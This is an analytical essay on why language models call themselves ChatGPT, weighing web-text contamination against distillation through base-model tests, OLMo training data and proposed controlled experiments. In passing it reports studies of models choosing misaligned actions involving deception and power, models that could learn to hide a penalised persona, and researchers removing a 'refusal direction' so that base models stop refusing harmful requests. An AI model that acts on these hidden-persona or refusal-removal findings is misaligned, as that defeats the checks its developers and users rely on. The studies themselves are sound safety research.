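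A commenter on *the void* compared this to writing half of a dialogue in which your character is an alien called a xyzzy. You have notes about its planet, its climate and some typical remarks, but the other writer asks about its favourite video game. You make up an answer and then have to stay consistent with it.

The essay is mainly about character and safety, but a name is the simplest detail that a developer can leave unspecified. A model trained on text from after 2022 doesn't have to invent one, because the corpus is full of transcripts in which a chatbot in the same role has a name. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* calls the helpful assistant almost entirely "untethered from anything that could exist in the physical world", apart from the fact that such chatbots now exist. Their existence is enough to explain why a model gives one of their names as its own.

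Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, raised the most important objection. He replied to nostalgebraist that post-training overwhelms whatever a model expects from pretraining. In his hypothetical example, a model can have a good or a bad persona, and more web text about misbehaving AI shifts the balance between them by "a couple bits", each of which doubles the odds. Post-training, he argued, applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater.

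Measured in the same way, ChatGPT's 17 to 3 lead in the invented corpus is about 2.5 bits. Hubinger must be right that post-training can overturn a lead like that, and a modest number of examples with the correct name would probably be enough. But post-training only favours one behaviour over another if its examples or rewards do. If they never favour one name over another, even very strong training towards helpfulness and politeness won't remove "ChatGPT". Another participant made the same point about safety, saying that many different characters would behave well throughout training and that the pretraining text may determine which one the model ends up with.

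Two further replies limit the argument. Vivek Hebbar doubted that training weighs probabilities in the orderly way Hubinger's illustration assumes, and his objection applies equally to the calculations above. Chris Leong pointed out that the void is smaller than it was, because developers now write detailed specifications of their assistants. When a developer specifies a name, web text no longer determines it, at least in the situations that the training examples cover.

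The writer janus thought that earlier chatbots influence later models more than any discussion of AI does. janus imagined base models that tend to imitate Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. A developer could penalise every mention of Sydney, but the model might then learn to hide the resemblance without losing it. This was a thought experiment, not a measured result. If janus is right, penalising a model for saying "ChatGPT" would work less reliably than teaching it who it is and how it differs from ChatGPT.

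### Experiments on text about AI

Several experiments have tested whether text about an assistant changes how a model plays one. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The paraphrases were all in English and included no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Phrase completion therefore explains the result poorly. The result also means that articles about ChatGPT can shape an assistant even if they do not quote its output.

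In that test, however, the model went from a name in the prompt to the matching behaviour, whereas a model that falsely claims to be ChatGPT has to go from behaviour to name. The closest evidence for this comes from another experiment that Marks and colleagues also cite. A model trained on archaic bird names answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Learning a way of writing had changed what the model implied about who it was and when it lived. By the same logic, training a model to write like ChatGPT could make it more likely to say that it is ChatGPT, even if the new examples never mention the name.

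In the largest controlled experiment, Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on differing amounts of text about AI. Besides the filtered model, they trained an unfiltered one and two with added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One set of documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other described AI systems behaving well. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and made it choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action. For some of the questions, the synthetic documents covered the same scenario, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other questions had no matching documents.

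| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenario covered by synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, scenario not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is what we would expect from the conditional-probability argument. The added documents were only 1% of the corpus, but they must have been a very large share of the passages in which an AI faces those dilemmas. The drop from 40% to 6% is more informative, because no synthetic document covered those scenarios. The models seem to have learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves. This did not happen consistently, since the documents about bad behaviour had no effect outside the scenarios they covered. The two sets of questions also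 dealt with similar subjects, such as deception and the pursuit of power, so shared wording may explain some of the transfer.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The swamping Hubinger described did not happen here, though leading developers apply far more post-training than this. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that a behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model learned it thoroughly beforehand. If the same is true of names, a base model that constantly calls itself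 ChatGPT might be easier to correct than one that does so occasionally.

Tice and colleagues measured which actions their models chose and did not ask the models for a name. Their results therefore support one part of the explanation, that text about AI shapes the assistant role and that this influence partly survives post-training. The claim that models also learn a particular name from such text rests on the counting argument and on cases such as Grok.

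Studies of models' internal activity also support this explanation. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and others found a pattern of activity that tracks how strongly a model is acting as an AI assistant. Pushing the activity away from this pattern seemed to make models stop identifying as assistants. The same pattern existed in the base models, before any post-training, where it appeared to represent helpful human characters. This is good evidence that post-training uses a role the model has already learned. But the pattern is for assistants in general, and it doesn't show where a model stores the name that goes with the role.

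### Post-training that names no one

An assistant can say OpenAI made it even if none of its developer's example conversations mention OpenAI. The equation for character inference shows how. A base model given only the question "Who are you?" could answer as a forum member, a character in a novel or an AI. If the model gives the AI a probability of 20% (again an invented figure), and ChatGPT has a probability of 85% among AI speakers, the chance that the model answers "ChatGPT" is 0.20 × 0.85, or 17%.

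The developer now trains the model on thousands of conversations in which an assistant explains recipes and corrects code. Each example makes the model more likely to treat the speaker of the reply as a patient, knowledgeable AI than as a bored forum member. None of the conversations mentions ChatGPT or requires the assistant to give a name, so the training doesn't weaken the association between AI assistants and ChatGPT. If the probability that the speaker is an AI rises to 99%, the chance that the model says it is ChatGPT rises to 0.99 × 0.85, or 84%, which is five times what it was before this training.

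The calculation assumes that post-training doesn't change the 85% figure. The experiment with the bird names suggests that the figure could rise if the example conversations resemble ChatGPT's answers in style. Even examples in which the assistant says "I'm an AI assistant" and gives no name may not help much. They teach the model a good answer when a user asks what it is, but if the user then asks who made it, the model still relies on what it learned from the web.

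*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that post-training may not select against behaviour that fits what a model learned in pretraining, so the behaviour persists. Assistants partway through post-training show the same pattern. Marks and colleagues say that one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the assistant is an AI. At that stage, assistants sometimes say they want to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. No developer would have trained them to want this. *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?* cites another case from Anthropic's documentation, where an early version of Claude 4 sometimes produced text similar to transcripts that researchers had published with a paper on deceptive behaviour in AI.

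In these cases, post-training had set the model's role, and published text had supplied some of what it said in that role. Developers notice when a model talks about paperclips and remove the behavior, but a wrong name is less alarming. In 2023, a small team could easily have released a model without asking it in several languages who had made it.

### What the mechanism predicts

A model should never call itself ChatGPT if all of its training text, including the text used in post-training, dates from before November 2022, because the name was not yet on the web. It could still say that OpenAI made it, since OpenAI was already well known for GPT-3. One participant in the discussion of *the void* proposed giving modern post-training to a base model from before ChatGPT, such as the open model BLOOM, to test whether later web text had taught models to cheat on their tasks. The same experiment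 would work for names, but only if the example conversations used in post-training don't contain the name ChatGPT. Another participant knew of no open collection of assistant conversations older than OpenAssistant's, which came out some months after ChatGPT. If a model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT does claim to be ChatGPT, the name must have come from its later training or from the prompt.

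Base models should also claim to be ChatGPT more often than finished models do, provided that the tester gives the base model the assistant role and the developer has taught the finished model its own name. Without that role, the base model may answer as a forum member. If post-training doesn't teach the model its correct name, it can make the false claim more common, as in the example above. Testing base models directly is useful because it excludes the effects of post-training. Even *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which looks for signs of copying, acknowledges that models probably take in other models' outputs from public web data during pretraining.

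The default should depend on language. A model is most likely to keep giving a false name in languages where another assistant's name is common in web text and the developer's identity examples are scarce. A model that names itself correctly in English may therefore fail in Japanese or Russian. If its mistakes were unrelated to the names common in each language, that would count against the explanation.

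Finally, the default should change as other assistants become common on the web, and the surveys of finished models from 2026 can be used to check this. Suppose the invented corpus gains another 30,000 English documents in which an AI names itself, 5,000 as ChatGPT and 25,000 as Claude. ChatGPT now has 22,000 of the 50,000 self-introductions, or 44%, and Claude has 50%. Software that always picks the most likely name would switch from ChatGPT to Claude, even though more documents name ChatGPT than before. In practice the change should lag behind the web, because developers still train on old snapshots, including those from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT had much less competition.

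## What base models say when asked to play the assistant

If models learn the name "ChatGPT" from web text, base models should already use it when prompted to act as an assistant. Few researchers have tested this, and much of the evidence comes from studies of other questions.

### Identity scores before and after post-training

The most direct numbers come from *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, in which Lee and colleagues scored how often a model falsely named itself as another well-known model. They used prompts designed to make a model contradict its usual account of itself. For two models, they scored both the base version and the post-trained one:

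| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues took a model giving a false name as a sign of distillation, and concluded that base models show more distillation than their post-trained versions. They also found a high degree of distillation in most well-known models except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, though that finding is based partly on how similar the models' answers were.

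Web contamination explains the scores in the table at least as well as copying does. A company that distils a rival's model usually does so in post-training, by using the rival's answers as examples, as the Stanford researchers did with Alpaca. If the false names came from this, we would expect them to become more common after post-training. They became rarer, so the models must have picked up many of them earlier, when most of their training text came from the web. Alibaba or Meta could still have copied a rival, either by adding its outputs to the pretraining corpus or by distilling it in post-training while teaching their own model the correct name. But the scores don't favour either possibility over an ordinary web crawl.

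The post-trained scores probably depend mostly on how thoroughly each developer taught its model a name. After post-training, Llama's score was about 80 times Qwen's, but the Llama base model's score was only 1.4 times the Qwen base model's. The large gap between the finished models therefore isn't good evidence that they learned from very different text. Some of the gap may also come from size, since the Llama model has ten times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

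In Maczan's comparison of other models, disclaimers about being a language model became more common after post-training. Together, the two studies suggest that post-training strengthens the assistant role and corrects the name that goes with it if the developer supplies one.

The scores are a poor measure of how strongly a base model defaults to ChatGPT. They count every false name alike, whether Claude or ChatGPT. A base model may also reply as a human or write nonsense, which lowers its score. ChatGPT's share of the replies in which Qwen named an AI could therefore be much higher than Qwen's score of 0.208.

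The prompts are a more serious problem, because some of them already contained words about identity. When Lee and colleagues excluded these prompts, the confusion score of DeepSeek-V3, a finished model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. GPT-4o was similarly swayed when Lehr and colleagues asked it which version of Claude it was. A base model may be even easier to lead, because nobody has taught it a name.

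To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to know which names each base model gives and when its crawl ended. If the names come from the web, base models from different companies with crawls from the same period should give a similar mix of names. If a company added a rival's outputs itself, its base model should give that rival's name far more often than other base models of the same age do. A single score that combines all false names can't show either pattern.

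### Refusals in models older than ChatGPT

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse harmful requests only in post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and the chat version of each. One of the base models is older than ChatGPT, which allows a comparison across time. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and read the replies as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

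Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT. The third, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and program code, made up less than 10% of the corpus and were unlikely to contain a chatbot's refusals. LLaMA still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can evidently learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's output.

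Other base models trained on text from before ChatGPT's release also reportedly refuse some harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and others with showing this earlier for the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training text ended in September 2022. A commenter on their post reported that Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a 2020 corpus called the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful requests.

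Participants offered two explanations for these early refusals. People often write sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" on the web, so a model may continue a request with a common reply. Alternatively, the label "assistant" may matter, because people expect an assistant to refuse a harmful order. One commenter said a base model would probably predict that a character labeled "henchman" would refuse less often.

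LLaMA's refusals were often short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long and moralistic explanations. Vicuna had learned how ChatGPT refuses, because its developers had tuned LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often sounded like a chat model before any post-training, but LLaMA did so only after it was tuned on ChatGPT's answers.

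Web contamination would produce this difference. Text from before 2022 was enough to teach a model that assistants sometimes refuse requests, and ChatGPT's answers could then have taught it how to word the refusals. Names should work similarly. A base model can play an assistant without having seen any text from ChatGPT, but it has to learn the name "ChatGPT" from text that contains it.

Kissane and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones to get a "refusal direction", a pattern that researchers can add to a model's activity or remove from it. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost entirely stopped them from refusing. The direction taken from a chat model also worked in the corresponding base model, which suggests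 that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism.

In LLaMA's base model, removing the direction did not stop the refusals. Adding it often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't help. They suggest that the newer models may have learned their refusal mechanism from ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data. They also note that LLaMA was a weaker model, which sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering, and that pretraining methods had changed since it was trained. Comparing one old model with two new ones cannot separate these causes.

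Refusal rates can depend heavily on the prompt. The participant who tested Pythia repeated the test with Vicuna's two-sentence system prompt, which introduces "an artificial intelligence assistant" that gives helpful and polite answers. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, although many of the refusals were incompetent. Kissane and colleagues used a different layout for each of their three base models, so the similar rates for LLaMA and the newer models are not a precise comparison. Differences in prompts would also affect any comparison of how often base models claim to be ChatGPT.

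### What DeepSeek's base model writes

More recent evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which DeepSeek released alongside its finished assistant. *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?* prompted it with one sentence introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. The model wrote 50 continuations for each assistant, at a temperature of 1 and up to 2,000 tokens long. None of the three assistants was available when DeepSeek collected its training text, so the model could not be repeating their real conversations.

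The base model usually began by adding details about the assistant. In one sample it introduced GPT-5 as "an AI language model developed by OpenAI". When the human then asked how GPT-5 felt, it replied that, as an AI language model, it had no feelings. The base model had no post-training, but this is almost word for word ChatGPT's boilerplate. Another sample also described GPT-5 as an AI developed by OpenAI, but set the conversation in Boston in 2017. The Claude-5 samples included a different stock sentence, in which the assistant called itself Claude and said Anthropic had created it to be "helpful, harmless, and honest".

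The model had therefore learned which maker and which stock phrases go with which name. The samples don't show which identity it takes by default, because the opening sentence always supplied a name. The model also sometimes gave the human an assistant's name or stock phrases. In a Grok-5 sample, the speaker in the human's place was called Prometheus and began an answer with "As a large language model". In another, Grok greeted the human as "Chat-GPT". The experimenter thought such samples showed that the web contains many conversations between chatbots. They could also result from a base model mixing up the two speakers' turns.

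Nobody has counted how many of the 150 continuations contained OpenAI's name or boilerplate. Many were incoherent, and some were stories or excerpts from papers about AI. The experimenter used Claude models to summarise them and flag some for review, then published the conversations that seemed most typical of each theme. The experimenter described the experiment as "nowhere near sufficient". The complete set is public, so somebody could still count them.

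nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void*, posted samples from the same base model to show that it was already familiar with the way chatbots talk. One prompt used a chat template, named no assistant and asked how to make a quick buck. The model replied with a numbered list of tips under bold headings, such as freelancing and selling things online. Two other prompts looked like Python code that sends a question to a commercial model and prints the reply. The question offered to grant the model one wish. As OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the base model wished for peace and understanding. As Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, it said, "I'm an AI language model, so I don't have personal wishes like a human."

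The Haiku reply opens much like ChatGPT's best-known disclaimer, although the prompt named Anthropic's model. The phrase may have become associated with AI assistants in general, but Claude models have used similar phrases too, and this is only one sample. nostalgebraist picked each example by hand from two to ten candidates, mostly to avoid strange formatting, and warned readers not to make too much of the details. One of the rejected samples contained a wish to kill the president. In the code format, the model often confused the two roles until nostalgebraist added a comment explaining who was making the wish.

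None of these prompts included a question about the model's name. The one with the chat template came closest to testing default identity, since it named no assistant, but it called for advice about money, which a model can give without introducing itself. Asking the same model "Who are you?" a few hundred times in that template would be easy and much more informative.

The template matters because a helpful speaker need not be an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and others, 2026) found that the assistant's pattern of activity represents helpful humans in base models. The researchers added the pattern at different strengths to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had the models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions at each strength. As the pattern got stronger, the speakers more often described supportive professions,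 such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. They also called themselves friendly, kind and helpful more often.

None of these openings mentioned an AI. A tester whose prompts don't indicate that the speaker is an AI may likewise find very few claims to be ChatGPT and wrongly conclude that the corpus contains no text from ChatGPT.

### What counts as a base model

A false name from a base model is good evidence of web contamination only if the model's pretraining text came from the web. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* almost immediately questioned whether this was true of the models it tested. One wondered whether the models had been given some safety training before release and recommended Pythia, whose training data is public. Others quoted the developers' technical reports. Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2 included text written by earlier Qwen models, along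 with "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

Both practices can change how a base model plays the assistant. Instruction data consists of requests followed by good answers, so it teaches much the same thing as the example conversations used in post-training. Filtering out unsafe text removes many passages in which somebody complies with a harmful request, which may make refusal the more likely continuation. The participant who raised these points initially thought filtering explained the refusals better than ChatGPT's text did, but retracted the comment because that explanation could not account for LLaMA 1.

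Qwen 1.5's base model behaved as though it had been trained on conversations in an assistant format. It handled its chat template well, whereas Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until Kissane and colleagues changed the template. They listed the uncertainty about the training data as a limitation and acknowledged that it blurs the line between base and chat models. Of their three models, they were confident in calling only LLaMA 1 a pure base model.

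Qwen2 is technically a base model because Alibaba trained it only to predict the next token, but its corpus contained more than web text. The same may well be true of Qwen 2.5, which had the identity score of 0.208. A false name could have come from a crawled page, synthetic data or instruction examples. If some of those examples were answers from a rival's model, the base model would already be a product of distillation.

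Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, in which they continue next-token training on a smaller and better selection of text. The models that Tice and colleagues call base models had gone through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the tests. A developer could also use this stage to teach a model its name. Testing the model before post-training would then reveal little about what it had learned from the web.

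*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* introduces the assistant at the beginning of pretraining. It uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to write short first-person comments, 53 tokens long on average, that judge a document by a set of written values. It inserts these into about 10% of the documents, each after the special marker that later introduces the assistant in post-training. The comments add only about 0.55% to the training text. This method trains the base model in the assistant role on text its developer chose, so a tester would need a list of everything else in the corpus to know what the model learned from the web.

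### Models trained only on old text

Models trained on historical text avoid most of these complications because their training data should contain nothing about chatbots. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on books, parliamentary debates, court records and other texts from 1700 to 1913.

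In practice, modern text gets into collections of old writing. An earlier version of talkie could correctly name the president of the United States in 1936, and the current one can produce some facts about the United Nations. Old books reach a corpus through modern libraries, which add stamps, catalogue entries and introductions. Luo and colleagues mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that outputs "Digitized by Google". It learned the notice from the many scanned books that contain it. A model could learn ChatGPT's disclaimers in the same way, as stock sentences in text collected for another reason.

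Post-training can bring in modern text too. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made example conversations because these would teach talkie modern ideas of how a chat assistant should behave. They started with examples made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and finished with synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier version of talkie answered in lists after the reward stage, although Claude had only rated answers in that stage. So a model can pick up a modern chatbot's habits just from the chatbot's ratings.

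Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's example conversations. Each answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. They made one set of 1,000 examples and another of 287,860. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller set, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The rule makes it practically impossible for the answers to teach the model the name of a modern assistant.

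If talkie or TypewriterLM ever claimed to be ChatGPT, we could be fairly sure that the name came from leaked text or from post-training. Levine and colleagues do not report asking talkie who it is. Its answer would be of limited use anyway, because a model trained on text up to 1930 lacks more than knowledge of ChatGPT. It has no clear concept of a conversational computer program, and errors in the scanned text make it learn less from the same amount of training. Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same design as talkie but trained on FineWeb. The twin differs from talkie in all these ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT-related text.

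A much better control would be a model whose training text ends just before ChatGPT's release. In the discussion of *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a commenter claims that some models trained on text from before 2022, and given no name in post-training, say they are Siri or Alexa. The comment doesn't identify the models or link to a test, so it is weak evidence. But it fits the idea that models take the name from web text about AI assistants, since a great deal of that text was about Siri and Alexa before ChatGPT. Copying would also be a poor explanation, since no developer would have distilled a language model from Siri.

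Existing models are suitable for testing this. Luo and colleagues list several families of models with a separate version for each annual cutoff between 2000 and 2024. Researchers trained these mainly for work on finance, where training data from after the period being studied would spoil the results. The largest have 4 billion parameters. A researcher could give the versions from 2021 to 2024 the same plain-text conversation and measure the probability of each assistant's name. If the name comes from web text, "ChatGPT" should appear only in the later versions. The 192 small models that Hugging Face trained on individual snapshots would allow a finer comparison, if their weights are still available. Stated cutoffs are not always accurate, so the researcher should first check them by testing each model on recent events.

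Larger surveys of recent models do not fill this gap. *Who do llms self identify as* surveyed 190 models, 180 of them through commercial APIs, where developers normally offer finished assistants rather than base models.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Models from different years still differ in more than their exposure to ChatGPT, so a controlled experiment would train two models from scratch on the same recent web crawl, with no synthetic or instruction data. In one copy of the crawl, a program would replace "ChatGPT" with an invented name, such as "Calder", and "OpenAI" with an invented company. It would also have to replace abbreviations, related product names and spellings in other languages. Everything else would stay the same, including the articles, the disclaimers and the style of the answers.

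The researchers would first prompt both base models to play the assistant and ask for their names in several languages. If the second model answered "Calder" about as often as the first answered "ChatGPT", the name must have come from the crawl, because there is no real assistant called Calder that could have supplied it.

They would then give each base model three kinds of post-training, using the same user questions every time but different answers:

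| Answers used in post-training | Model from the original crawl | Model from the altered crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, with no assistant named | "ChatGPT" can come only from the web | "Calder" can come only from the web |
| Written by ChatGPT, with all names removed | More claims to be ChatGPT than with human answers would be an effect of style | More claims to be Calder than with human answers would be an effect of style |
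| Written by ChatGPT, with names left in | "ChatGPT" can come from the web or from the answers | "ChatGPT" comes from the answers and "Calder" from the web |

The bottom row includes the ordinary case in which an outsider sees a model claim to be ChatGPT and can't tell why. In the altered crawl, the two possible sources have different names, so the researchers could measure how much each contributes. They could also vary the number of ChatGPT answers to see how many are needed to outweigh the web.

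Parts of this design already exist. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares models post-trained on the same questions with two different sets of answers. One set has the original answers, mostly ChatGPT's from WildChat, and the other has new answers from Qwen3.5. The paper measures values, refusals and general ability, and its models are public, so anyone could ask them their names. The filtered and unfiltered models of Tice and colleagues are less suitable than they look. Most of their pretraining text comes from DCLM, a corpus built from pre-2023 Common Crawl snapshots, so the filter had hardly any ChatGPT text to remove.

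The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute by the standards of the field. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips per model. The main experiment needs only two such pretraining runs, or about 40,000 hours, because all three kinds of post-training can start from the same base model. Repeating the runs with a different random order of documents would show how much the names vary by chance.

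Two more runs could test whether it matters when the text appears in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that comments added only at the end did not improve behaviour in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in its smaller models to 19 in its larger ones. The two studies used different kinds of text, so neither result necessarily applies to names. If late text has the stronger effect on names, and a developer saves its newest web pages for midtraining, a fairly small number of those pages could lead its model to call itself "ChatGPT".

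## Which finished models still claim to be ChatGPT, and which name another assistant

Developers normally replace the default identity during post-training, using example conversations in which the assistant gives its correct name and maker. By 2026 this usually worked. In the survey of 190 models above, the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. The remaining errors tend to occur in situations the examples didn't cover, and the wrong names mostly belong to a few well-known assistants.

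### How 24 conversations teach a name

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models, so anyone can read the examples that taught OLMo 2 its name. The published file contains only 24 distinct examples, each repeated several times. In one, a user asks "What is your name?" and the assistant replies that it is OLMo, which stands for "Open Language Model". In others, it names Ai2 as its maker or denies being ChatGPT.

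Only 13 of the 24 answers mention OLMo or Ai2 in ordinary text. Most of the others respond to greetings, blank messages and other odd cases, such as a question about the assistant's favourite drink. All the conversations are in English, and none contains the question "Who are you?"

Each example makes the correct name more likely after a particular question, and part of this change carries over to questions that Ai2 did not include. Suppose that the model initially prefers "ChatGPT" to "OLMo" by about 1,000 to 1, or 10 bits, and that the examples shift the odds by 20 bits for the questions they contain. (Both figures are invented.) For any other question, the result depends on how much of the shift carries over:

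| Share of the shift that carries over | Odds | Probability of "OLMo" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 to 1 for OLMo | 99.9% |
| 75% | 32 to 1 for OLMo | 97% |
| 50% | Even | 50% |
| 25% | 32 to 1 for ChatGPT | 3% |

A model can therefore give its correct name almost always in one language and almost never in another, even though the training had some effect in both. The same difference can appear between usual and unusual wordings of the question.

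Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested unusual wording by asking 16 models about themselves indirectly. One prompt imagines a museum exhibit about the model in 50 years and asks the model to finish the sentence "This creation was developed by". In another, a film detective has to point at the organisation responsible. They used 12 prompts, three with images, and ran ten conversations for each. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions.

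Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus directly claimed a wrong identity in 74% of these conversations, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 61%. The next versions of the two models did so in 14% and 11%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had rates close to zero.

The high rates probably exaggerate the problem. Several prompts invite the model to make up a story, and the follow-up questions press it for an answer. Krishna and Jain also found that their judge model did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. The drop between versions is more convincing because both versions received the same prompts. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened their identity training, but did not test this.

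Developers can't easily predict how people will ask about a model's identity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a collection of 3,152 questions about AI identity from about 750 people in 49 countries. Only 31% of people asked directly when the situation was ambiguous, and people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. These people wanted to know whether they were talking to an AI, not which one, but a short list of questions about names would probably also miss many of the ways people ask.

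### Why OLMo says it is ChatGPT

In the survey of 190 models, the Instruct versions of OLMo, which Ai2 trains for ordinary conversation, often misidentified themselves, consistently as ChatGPT. They could have learned this from web text or from post-training, where Ai2 uses many answers written by OpenAI's models. Ai2 publishes its data, so researchers can compare the two sources.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted stock assistant phrases in several sets of training text. These included Dolma v1.7, a large pretraining corpus from Ai2, and the example conversations and preference data from OLMo 2's post-training. Preference data pair a better answer with a worse one to teach the model to favour the better. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

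| Phrase | Dolma v1.7 | Example conversations | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |

At these rates, "as an AI language model" appears about 730 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and about 1,700 times in the example conversations' 0.65 billion, although Dolma is 4,000 times larger.

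Šekrst tested the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2's base model at 32 points during its training and found that it did not learn this language from its pretraining text, though she had expected it to. At the end of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a 0.1% probability as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". It gave a much higher probability to "access", which is far more common after "I don't have" in ordinary text. Training on the example conversations raised the probability of "feelings" to 25%.

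Training on the example conversations also made the model write as an AI in the first person more often. In response to prompts about inner life, the base model did so in 1.8% of its continuations, and the figure rose to 31.1% after this training. It fell to 7.1% when Šekrst removed the chat template. Across all of pretraining, 74% of the passages in which the model wrote as an AI came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

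These results are evidence against the idea that OLMo 2 learned the assistant role from the web. But none of the phrases names ChatGPT, and a base model can associate chatbots with ChatGPT without using any of them. Dolma v1.7 is also only a stand-in for the corpus Ai2 used, most of which came from DCLM, the corpus of pre-2023 web snapshots. The age of those snapshots makes post-training a more likely source of the name in OLMo 2, but it also means the result may not hold for models trained on newer web pages.

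The evidence about who wrote the examples is more direct for the next generation, Olmo 3. Tice and colleagues, who reused its post-training data, list 302,406 examples from WildChat, about 14% of the example conversations. Ai2 states in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so it openly trained the model on OpenAI's outputs.

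Some of WildChat's users asked the assistant what it was. If GPT-4.1 answered this without a system prompt, it probably named OpenAI, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Lehr and colleagues. Ai2 filtered its examples before training, and a filter for the names of other developers would remove the answers that contained them. The remaining answers would still have GPT-4.1's style, which might be enough to suggest OpenAI's name.

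Preference tuning is a less likely source. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes how Ai2 took the better answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, neither of which is an OpenAI model. This stage would also do little to make Olmo call itself Qwen, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers, and both come from Qwen models.

The system prompt can also affect which name a model gives. FriendliAI's *Model Details* lists a default prompt for Olmo 3 7B Instruct that describes the model as "a helpful function-calling AI assistant" but doesn't name it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) includes written reasoning from Olmo 3.1 32B Think that contains the words "the system prompt says I'm Olmo". Users of that version may therefore see the correct name whatever the model learned in training.

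Post-training is the more likely source of OLMo's claims to be ChatGPT, but nobody has shown this directly. A tester could ask every released stage of the model, from the base model to the finished assistant, for its name. Even if "ChatGPT" first became a common answer after training on the example conversations, the name could still come from the web, because post-training on data that names no assistant can bring out a name learned in pretraining.

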